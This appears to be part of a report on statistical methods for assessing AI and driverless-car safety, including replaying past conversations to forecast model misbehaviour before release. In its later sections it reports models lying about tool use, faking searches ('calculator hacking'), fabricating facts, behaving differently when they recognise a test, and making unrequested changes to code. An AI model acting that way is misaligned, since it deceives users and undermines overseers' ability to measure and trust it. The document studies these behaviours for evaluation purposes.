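Between-task variance measures how much the true success rate differs from one task to another. Within-task variance is the chance error in the measured success rate for one task, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of runs of that task. Running each task more times therefore reduces only the within-task variance, while adding tasks reduces how much both variances contribute to the error in the average success rate.

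Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with true success rates between 0 and 1, and ran each task 20 times. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, but the correct figure is 0.073, nearly three times as large. The 400 runs therefore estimate the average only as precisely as about 46 independent runs would. Unlimited further runs on the same 20 tasks would lower the standard error only to about 0.071, while running 400 different tasks once each would lower it to 0.025.

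The correct standard error depends on the claim. For a claim about only those 20 tasks, differences between tasks don't matter, and the standard error is 0.020. Similarly, a chatbot's record from 20 contexts can give precise rates for those contexts but leave the rate in a 21st very uncertain. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't fix an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

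Test prompts can also depend on one another without being exact repeats, for example when several are rewordings of one harmful request. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts by similarity of meaning and add those groups to a hierarchical model. On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, this reduced the average error in performance estimates by 4% to 73%. A company could group real conversations in the same way before counting them as exposure, but it would still have to decide how similar two conversations must be to belong in the same group.

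### Partial pooling in AI evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has released software for this kind of analysis, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The software is designed for tests in which each result is expensive and a task may have fewer than 20 data points. Its statistical model can have several layers, such as questions within benchmarks, benchmarks within domains, and domains within each AI model.

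In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Counting every question equally gives an overall score of about 78%. The hierarchical model gives about 66%, midway between the two domain scores. Luettgau and colleagues say the simple average overestimates performance, but the two figures describe different mixes of use. An average for a deployed model should be weighted by the model's actual usage, which might match neither mix.

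With thousands of questions in each domain, the prior has little influence on the separate scores, but it could matter a great deal in small samples. The demonstration assumes that domains typically differ by about 0.1 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures). The actual gap between coding and reasoning was about 1.8. If the spread were fixed at 0.1, the results from a domain with only 20 questions would get about 5% of the weight in that domain's estimate. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before fitting the model, which could reveal that the prior makes such a gap nearly impossible.

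The beta-binomial model is the counterpart of the Gamma-Poisson model for success rates. Its prior acts like a number of earlier successes and failures. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give an invented example with two AI models and three tasks. Both AI models get half the answers right on two large tasks. On a third task with 200 questions, model A gets 100 right and model B gets 115. A standard resampling method finds no clear difference in their average scores, but the hierarchical model identifies B as better, which is correct in the simulation.

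Most of that conclusion comes from the prior. It carries as much weight as about 4,000 earlier answers per task, with 50% correct for model A and 52.5% for model B. If both models had scored the same on every task in the new test, the estimated difference would have been about 1.2 percentage points instead of 1.3, and B would still have been judged better. Strong priors are reasonable when they come from relevant earlier data, but someone who reads only the final interval can't tell how much of it comes from the new test.

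Pooled estimates can also be less sensitive to the choice of statistical model than estimates for individual contexts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks, about half of them with help from language models. Few people finished the harder tasks, so the researchers pooled the five in a hierarchical model after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical new task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other statistical models gave similar pooled estimates but differed on the individual tasks. A claim about a single context based on pooled data may therefore depend heavily on which statistical model is used.

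Sometimes the data can't support a comparison. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) study leaderboards that rank AI models running inside different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. If testers ran one model only in scaffold X and another only in scaffold Y, they couldn't tell whether a difference in scores came from the models or the scaffolds. A hierarchical model would still produce an estimate, because its priors would stand in for the missing data. Hardy and colleagues warn that priors can't link groups that share no data, and that getting an estimate isn't evidence that the data support it.

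Their own data do link the benchmarks, since nine of the 54 models appear on all nine benchmarks in the main dataset and one scaffold appears on eight. Even so, most of the uncertainty in ranking the underlying models comes from having tried so few scaffolds. Adding unlimited tasks would improve the reliability of those rankings by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deployment records can have the same gap. If all of a chatbot's Swahili speakers use a new version and all its English speakers use the old one, pooling can't separate the effect of the language from that of the version. To separate them, the company would need some English speakers on the new version or some Swahili speakers on the old one.

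Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, combine evidence across tasks without requiring the tasks to be alike. An AI model scores every item, and people check a random sample in each task. Data from the other tasks show how the AI scores usually relate to human judgements, and the checked items in the task itself then correct any remaining bias. If the tasks are very different, the confidence interval may be wider than it could have been, but it stays centred on the right value. The interval's accuracy relies on a large-sample approximation, so the method suits common errors better than rare ones. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, 50 human checks will almost certainly find no failures to use in correcting the AI scores.

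## Carrying evidence over to a new setting or version

Partial pooling needs failures from several contexts to estimate how much the contexts differ. Often there are only two contexts, an old one with a long clean record and a new one with almost none. This happens when a robotaxi company opens in a second city or a developer replaces a language model with a newer one. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give the old record.

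In practice, evidence from an earlier setting or version is usually accepted in full or not at all. Engineers call a system "proven in use" when they accept its past service as evidence for a new application. In the United States, a new medical device can get simplified approval if its maker shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that nobody seemed to have expressed these ideas mathematically, so it was unclear how much confidence they justified. IEC 61508 is stricter and accepts past service only for an identical system under identical conditions.

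Reusing the whole record can be disastrous. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 because of software carried over from Ariane 4, where it had worked. But discarding the record is wasteful. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that the identical-system rule is too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. If so, the old record is still relevant after a small change, though somewhat less so, and it is hard to work out how much less.

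### Reasoning from a few beliefs

Ordinary Bayesian inference could answer this, but it needs a prior that assigns a probability to every possible pair of old and new failure rates. Hardly anyone has beliefs that detailed. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, needs only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. It uses the record to update every prior that fits those beliefs, then reports the lowest resulting confidence.

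The simplest case involves one setting and one belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes an assessor who is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a driverless car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, with no more than 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The assessor wants 95% confidence in the weaker claim that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

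Many priors fit the 90% belief, but it is easy to find the least favourable. Among cars that meet the goal, one that only just meets it is the least likely to produce a clean record, so the worst prior puts the whole 90% there. Among cars worse than human drivers, one that is only just worse is the most likely to produce a clean record, so the other 10% goes there. After n miles without a death, the confidence is

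0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

where ε is the goal and p is the human rate. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the record has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. That takes ln(2.11)/(p − ε), or 69 million miles, compared with 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million.

Under these beliefs, a single death greatly increases the mileage needed. To claim at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor with a flat prior needs 1.15 billion miles, and one using the conservative method needs 3.88 billion. The stated beliefs allow that a car that meets its goal may practically never kill anyone, and in that case one death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet its goal.

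The method is conservative only for the claim, record and beliefs it was applied to. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the worst prior for one claim on another gives over-optimistic results. Salako and Muhammad (2025) show how much the choice of prior matters in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. With a flat prior, 4,602 failure-free demands support 99% confidence that the next 46 will also succeed. When they kept only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, the same claim required 46,861.

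### From winter to summer

The most direct treatment of a change of setting is recent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has driven in one city through autumn and winter without a failure, and ask what this adds to a short summer record. The car and the roads stay the same, but the mix of rain, darkness, glare and traffic changes. They count exposure in scenarios, which are short sequences of events on the road, and want to claim that the car fails in at most 1 summer scenario in 1,000. The assessor has three beliefs:

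1. With 80% confidence, the failure probability in winter is at most 1 in 10,000.
2. With 80% confidence, the same is true in summer.
3. With 90% confidence, summer is no worse than winter.

The third belief rests on an analysis of conditions, in which adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

Let x be the failure probability in winter and y the one in summer. After n_A clean winter scenarios and n_B clean summer ones, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each pair (x, y) by

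(1 − x)^(n_A) × (1 − y)^(n_B)

The confidence in the claim is the share of the resulting total that belongs to pairs with y at or below 0.001. The optimisation searches all priors that satisfy the three beliefs to find the one that makes this share smallest.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that, with 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence rises from 0.844 with no winter record to about 0.899 with 1,000 winter scenarios, and then levels off. They calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence as much as about 120 summer ones would.

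The confidence levels off because of the 10% doubt in the third belief. The least favourable prior assigns that 10% to a car that is almost perfect in winter and just over the limit in summer. Such a car would pass any number of winter scenarios, so winter driving can't reduce its weight, and the 200 summer scenarios reduce it only to about 8%. Even if the winter record eliminated every other kind of unsafe car, the confidence could not exceed 0.78/(0.78 + 0.08), or about 0.9. Reaching 95% would take at least 960 clean summer scenarios however long the winter record was, compared with about 1,730 with no winter record.

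The published confidences look too high for the stated beliefs. With no winter driving, the problem reduces to the one-setting case, which gives 0.827 rather than the published 0.844. With 1,000 winter scenarios, at least one prior that satisfies all three beliefs gives only 0.847. That prior includes a 10% chance that the car is safe in summer but fails in every winter scenario. The clean winter record rules that possibility out, which also removes some of the support for a safe summer. An assessor would probably find the possibility absurd, but could exclude it only by stating a fourth belief. The general pattern doesn't depend on these figures, since the limit of about 0.9 follows from the 10% doubt.

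### From one version to the next

The same mathematics applies when the system changes and the setting stays the same. Littlewood and colleagues begin with an old system whose failure probability, p_A, is known exactly. An assessor has confidence c that its replacement is no worse. In the remaining cases the replacement might fail every time, so its expected failure probability could be as high as

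1 − c(1 − p_A)

If the old system fails once in 10,000 demands and c is 99%, this comes to about 1 in 100, which is 100 times the old system's failure rate. A little testing lowers the figure sharply, because a new system that fails very often would soon fail a test. If the new system passes 100 tests without a failure, the same calculation gives 1.4 in 10,000.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's range of possible failure rates as the prior for a new system, even when the assessor is certain that the new one is better. This can underestimate the new system's failure probability, although it seems cautious. Suppose the old system is equally likely to fail once in 100,000 demands or once in 100. If the new system has the same two possibilities, 1,000 tests without a failure practically rule out the bad one, and the expected failure probability falls to about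 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the developers improve the bad version so that it fails only once in 1,000 demands. The new system is certainly no worse than the old, but the bad version now has a 37% chance of passing all the tests. After the same test results, the expected failure probability is 28 in 100,000, over 25 times higher than under the old prior.

For cars, Zhao and colleagues calculated how many extra miles a new version needs after the old one has driven the 69 million required in the simple case. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs 19 million clean miles, and at 80% it needs between 170 and 180 million. The last figure is more than double what the old version needed, because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's safety but has only the comparison between versions as a basis for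 judging the new one. Any separate evidence about the new version, such as tests of its backup systems, should also go into the calculation.

More miles driven by the old version help only up to a point. At 99% confidence, 93 million miles without a fatal crash would remove the need to test the new version. After about 14 billion, a stage Zhao and colleagues call "too good to be true", the new version would need testing again. By then even a car that just meets its safety goal would probably have had a fatal crash, so the record increasingly favours the explanation that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one isn't.

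*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) starts from the problem that driverless cars change continuously and that repeating a large road test for every version seems unaffordable.

Language models raise the same problem more often, because developers replace them every few months. A popular chatbot collects new data so fast that its old record hardly matters for common failures, but data on rare contexts builds up slowly. In the earlier example with 1,000 contexts, the rarest had 0.013% of use. At 10 million conversations a day, it would take over seven months to collect the 300,000 failure-free conversations needed to claim at most 1 failure in 100,000 in that context. A model replaced after three months would not collect enough, so the claim would have to rely partly on data from earlier models.

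When evidence is carried over across several versions, the doubts about each replacement can add up. Given 90% confidence that each of four successive replacements is no worse than its predecessor, confidence that the last is no worse than the first could be as low as 60%. The comparisons also have to cover the specific context being assessed, since a new model can be safer on average but much worse in a rare context.

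### Extending use in steps

A developer can claim that a system will probably get through the next stage of use without a mishap, rather than that its failure rate will always be low. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much future use such a claim can cover. Their assessor starts with some confidence that the system has no design faults that could cause a mishap, and assumes nothing about how often it would fail if it had one.

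Let T be the amount of clean use so far. A faulty system with failure rate q gets through that period and then fails within the next 5T with probability

e^(−qT) − e^(−6qT)

If q is very low, the system will probably survive the next period too, and if q is high, it would probably have failed already. The worst case lies between them, at about 0.36 expected failures per T, where the expression reaches 0.58. With a 10% prior chance of a fault, the risk of a mishap in the next 5T is then about 6%. A clean record therefore supports use for another five times as long, with 94% confidence. For a full 95%, the assessor has to start at 92%:

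| Prior confidence in no faults | Further use supported, relative to past use | Further time supported with a steadily growing fleet, relative to time so far |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 72% | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The supported period is shorter for a steadily growing fleet because total use increases with the square of time. Total use reaches six times its present level when the fleet has been deployed for √6, or 2.45, times as long as it has now, so the supported period is 1.45 times the deployment so far. If a company doubles production after five years, total use grows faster and the supported period falls from 7.2 years to 5.8.

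Developers can use this to plan a release. A clean pilot of 10,000 conversations would support another 50,000, and if those also went well, the 60,000 together would support 300,000 more. Because the assessor gives a fault only a 10% chance to begin with, the total risk across all stages can't exceed 10%. But each stage has to resemble the last. If the pilot users are staff volunteers and the next stage is open to the public, the developer also needs an argument that the new users are no harder to serve safely.

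The method suits simple systems best. Bishop and colleagues think it could cover the whole life of a driverless truck in a mine, but only the early months of a car sold to the public. One mishap reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and any car with enough miles will eventually have one. Confidence that a chatbot has no faults of any kind would be hard to defend. Confidence is more plausible for a narrow kind of mishap that ordinary code prevents, such as sending a payment above a fixed limit. For complex systems, the assessor can replace "no faults" with a very low failure rate, but the evidence then supports only a period short enough for that rate to add almost no risk.

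### When the record omits the kind of failure

All these calculations treat failures as interchangeable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) shows that this can make a conservative method give far too optimistic results. Its example is a safety monitor that decides whether to overrule a driverless car's planned move. The monitor can fail by stepping in when there is no danger or by missing a real one. Before the monitor is used, the assessor is 90% confident that its total failure rate is below about 1 in 9 billion decisions, and is certain that neither kind of failure is rarer than 1 in 10¹⁵.

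Whether the log records the type of failure matters only after a failure has occurred. If a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first mistake, and the log records only that it failed, the assessor needs about 9 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence in the earlier claim. If the log also records the type of failure, the assessor needs about 10 trillion more, over 1,000 times as many.

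More information lowers confidence here because it allows a harsher reading of the evidence. If the failure is known to be a missed danger, for example, a critic can argue that good monitors almost never miss one and that their few mistakes are nearly all false alarms. The stated beliefs don't rule this out, so the missed danger counts heavily against the monitor. If the assessor also drops the minimum rate for each kind of failure, no amount of further success restores the confidence. An assessor who sees only the total number of failures doesn't account for this argument, so their conclusion only looks cautious. When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

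The same remedy applies to logs that omit the context. If a chatbot's log contains one failure in an unknown context, a cautious assessor has to assume it could have happened in any of them. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises by more than half in every context, instead of only in the one where the failure happened. Salako and Muhammad's example of a well-kept log labels each decision with the software version and the detailed conditions, such as a busy junction on a dry day at a certain speed. It also keeps the inputs so that someone can later judge whether the decision was right. This judgement can be difficult, because if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. An equivalent chatbot log would record the task, user group, setting, model version and type of failure, with enough of the conversation to judge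 the answer.

### Where the "no worse" belief comes from

These methods rely mostly on the belief that the new setting or version is no worse than the old one, which is an input to the mathematics. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for this belief, with quite different strengths.

The best reason to believe a new version is at least as safe as the old one is structural. If engineers add an independent safety monitor that can only shut a system down, every dangerous failure of the new system would also have been a failure of the old one, so the new failure rate can't be higher, whatever the old rate was. Some doubt remains because an added part occasionally makes things worse in a way nobody foresaw. Bug fixes give weaker support because they sometimes introduce new bugs, and the assessor's confidence should depend on how often similar fixes have reduced reliability.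 A better development process gives still weaker support. It produces better systems on average, but the new system may be unusually poor for its process, or the old one unusually good.

Retraining a language model is closest to a change of process, because it can alter the model's behaviour anywhere. Adding a filter that blocks dangerous answers is closer to adding a monitor, but the filter can also introduce new failures, such as blocking urgent medical advice.

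Evidence about a new setting can look stronger than it is. In the winter and summer example, the shares of adverse scenarios (14% in winter and 9% in summer) can be measured, but the calculation gives no way to derive 90% confidence from them. If the car fails ten times as often in adverse scenarios as in ordinary ones, the smaller share makes summer about 20% safer. That advantage disappears if ordinary scenarios are about 50% riskier in summer, perhaps because more cyclists and children are on the streets.

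Expert confidence has been badly wrong before. Bishop and colleagues note that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start, despite expensive development and checking. A developer could test the belief that a new version is no worse than the last by counting how often its past releases were worse than the ones before them, but that history is a small sample. If none of the last 20 releases was worse, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one will be is 14%, which supports only 86% confidence that it won't be. Supporting 99% confidence would take 299 releases with none worse, or about 75 years at four releases a year. Comparing the versions separately in many contexts would give more data, but one training change can affect all the contexts at once, so the comparisons would be worth far fewer independent ones.

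## Replaying and reweighting past use to predict a new deployment

An assessor can sometimes use data instead of assuming that a new setting or version is no worse. If only the mix of uses changes, the old record may be enough to recalculate the failure rate. A developer replacing a language model can run the new model on the old one's conversations and check its answers before any user sees them.

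### Reweighting an old record

Suppose a chatbot company has checked 10,000 randomly chosen conversations. Questions about medicines make up 1% of use, so 100 of the conversations are about them. Reviewers find 2 failures among those 100 and 20 among the other 9,900, an overall failure rate of 0.22%. A pharmacy chain then adopts the chatbot, and the company expects questions about medicines to grow to 30% of use.

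To predict the new failure rate, an analyst gives each past conversation an importance weight:

weight = new share of use / old share of use

A conversation about medicines has a weight of 0.30/0.01, or 30, and any other conversation has a weight of 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. The predicted rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the total weight of all the conversations, which is still 10,000:

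(2 × 30 + 20 × 0.71)/10,000 ≈ 0.74%

The rate more than triples although the chatbot hasn't changed. But about four-fifths of the estimate comes from two failures about medicines. If reviewers had happened to find only one, the estimate would be 0.44%, and if they had found three, it would be 1.04%.

The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. Suppose chance affects every conversation's outcome to the same degree, with variance σ². The weighted average then has a variance of σ² times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the summed weights. An ordinary average of n conversations has a variance of σ²/n. The two are equal when

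n = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the pharmacies this is 10,000²/94,950, so the 10,000 conversations are worth about 1,050. The loss depends on how far the rare context grows:

| New share of medicines | Weight of a conversation about medicines | Effective sample size | Conversations that count if none failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 5 | 8,600 | 2,000 |
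| 10% | 10 | 5,500 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 1,050 | 333 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column applies to a record without failures. Bishop and Povyakalo showed that a cautious assessor of such a record has to allow for all the risk being in the context with the largest weight, so the record counts as 10,000 divided by that weight. For the pharmacies, the upper bound is 3/333, or 0.9%. Using the effective sample size in the rule of three would give about 0.3%, which is much too low.

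The effective sample size can also be too high when failures have occurred, because it assumes that all conversations are equally variable. Here, the context that grows fails ten times as often as the rest. The standard error of the 0.74% estimate is 0.42 percentage points, about the same as 415 ordinary conversations would give.

### Contexts missing from the record

Reweighting works only if every future context already appears in the record, because calculating a context's weight means dividing by its old share of use, which can't be zero. If 2% of future conversations will be in Swahili and the record has none, the analyst can reweight the other 98%, but the true failure rate could be up to two percentage points higher than the reweighted estimate.

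New products create such gaps. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, staff who tried a model trained for long-running tasks saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had missed, and the company paused access. A record of short tasks would probably contain few or no such cases for an analyst to reweight.

The analyst also needs to know each context's share of use in the new deployment, which is usually a guess before launch. The weights can't correct for a change within a context, such as pharmacists asking harder questions about medicines than the public did.

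### Replaying conversations with a new model

Reweighting describes how the old system would do under a new usage mix. It can't predict how a new model will do, because the record contains only the old model's answers. In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a way round this that they call deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

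1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a set of automatic graders, one for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the rates they find as the forecast.
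5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

Here the assessor assumes that future prompts will resemble past ones and that the model behaves the same way in the replay as in real use, and tests both assumptions in step 5. The assessor doesn't need to assume that the new model is no worse than the old one.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They come from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour, including content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment, and forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

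The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4 the researchers registered their forecasts publicly before its release in March. They revised them in April, after the release but before looking at the real rates. This table shows some of the results, per 100,000 responses:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
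| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4. A forecast that the rate would stay at 11.0 would have been about three times too low.

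Most forecasts were much closer than that. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7.

### Comparing the forecasts with simpler ones

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care most about which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared their method with OpenAI's existing hard-prompt tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Nine categories have such tests, and across the three releases there were 13 cases in which a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

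The sample is small, and part of the gap comes from one category, extremism. No model failed any of the hard prompts for extremism, so they could not predict an increase or a decrease, and this accounts for three of their six misses. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

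The results don't support the study's main registered hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast rates better than assuming no change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

Williams and colleagues reasonably say that large changes matter most, but a developer can't identify the categories with large changes before release, because that requires the real rates. It can instead look for forecasts that differ sharply from the previous model's rates. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed by a factor of at least 1.5. Five were right about the direction, but the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) predicted an improvement when the rate got worse.

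The comparison of directions avoids some of this problem because the researchers compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. If the replay underestimates the rate of harassment for both models, the predicted direction may still be correct. Simulation therefore seems more useful for comparing two models than for showing that a failure rate is below some limit.

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. It was the only new type of misalignment the researchers knew of in this traffic, so this result is little evidence of how often such a search would miss a new type.

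### Where the errors came from

The researchers separated two sources of error: the replay environment and the source of the prompts. They first had GPT-5.4 respond to prompts from its own deployment and compared the resulting rates with its real ones. Because the prompts came from the right deployment, the differences were mainly due to the replay environment. They then kept the environment the same and compared GPT-5.4's responses to these prompts with its responses to prompts from GPT-5.2's deployment.

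The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, the largest error from the change in prompts would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate responses and the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this difference.

The 2.5 figure is encouraging for claims about a changed mix of uses, but it applies to one product over a few months. The overall mix can stay fairly steady while a narrow context grows many times over, as tax questions do in April. Williams and colleagues caution that their results aren't evidence about large changes in what a model can do, since users may respond by asking for different things.

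Misbehaviour rates also changed while the model stayed the same. For a typical category, the rate varied more within one deployment than it changed when one model replaced another. Changing the model mattered more only for the categories with the largest variation. OpenAI also updated its instructions to the models during these periods, so the prompts may not explain all of the variation. Either way, a bound calculated from December's conversations may not hold in January. The researchers drew prompts from a long period and now think using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

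The method replays only one response per conversation, which may also cause errors. The earlier turns come from the old model, so the replay can't show how the conversation would have gone with the new one. The forecast rate of encouraging emotional dependence was 10.6 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 32.1. Dependence may build up over many turns, which a single response would miss, though the replay environment could also explain the gap. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

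Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other software that may have changed since. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to imitate the tools' replies in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool replies, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

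### Whether models can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and the results then won't represent real use. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests. In its written reasoning, the model discussed how someone might be checking or scoring its work in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, but in 62% to 76% of traditional alignment tests.

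In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied, working as agents, responded worse to warnings and restrictions in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. A failure rate from artificial tests can therefore be too high as well as too low, which is a further reason to estimate rates from real prompts.

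### Conversations the replay leaves out

The study's sample is large but leaves out several kinds of use. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excludes business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, traffic through the programming interface that other companies use to build products, and Temporary Chats, which users can choose for conversations they don't want to keep. The forecasts therefore don't cover a hospital that uses the model through its own software or a patient who uploads a scan. Reweighting can't fill these gaps because the sample contains no such conversations to reweight.

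Researchers outside the company usually have no access to its private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category.

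That average is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but accuracy varied widely between categories. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a similar comparison with five models. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to work as an agent, such as lying about tools, than for the others. WildChat contains little agent work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

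An outside group could reweight WildChat to match today's usage mix, which might help with topics the dataset covers well. For long tasks with tools, a few old conversations would get very large weights, so the effective sample size would fall sharply.

### Rare contexts stay rare

Random sampling makes the forecasts representative, but it also leaves few prompts from contexts that were rare in past use. For the chatbot with 1,000 contexts, a random sample of 200,000 prompts would contain about 26,700 from the most common context and 27 from the rarest. If none of the 27 responses failed, the failure rate in that context could still be as high as 10%.

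Rare failures are hard to measure even without dividing the data. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample prompts likely to cause failures and then correct for the oversampling.

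A severe failure confined to a small context can be just as hard to find. In the check on GPT-5.4's real conversations, the researchers assumed that their search would notice any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 conversations. A sample of that size would include about 94 conversations from the rarest context. If a new type of misbehaviour appeared in a tenth of those, the sample would contain about nine cases, and the search might miss them all.

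### What a breakdown by context would need

Williams and colleagues report rates by type of misbehaviour, not by task or user group, so their breakdown has the same limitation as Waymo's breakdown by crash type. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, comes closer to a breakdown by context. Before the release, staff replayed recent internal coding sessions, took the ones the monitor flagged, and grouped them by the user's situation and what the model did wrong. This helped them find specific problems, such as the model making changes when the user had only asked a question. But the groups included only flagged sessions, so staff would also have to count the sessions where nothing went wrong to calculate a failure rate for each situation.

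A breakdown first needs a context label on every conversation, whether or not it contains a failure. The developer can infer the task or language from the text. User groups are harder to infer, partly because removing personal details to protect privacy may also remove clues to someone's age or occupation.

The developer could then sample each context separately. Dividing 200,000 replays equally among the 1,000 contexts would give each one 200. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate in the rarest context would fall from about 10% to 1.5%. The developer could still make a claim about the average failure rate by weighting each context by its real share of use, but the effective sample size would drop to about 6,800. A developer who wants both kinds of claim could run two samples, since replaying past use is far easier than waiting for new users.

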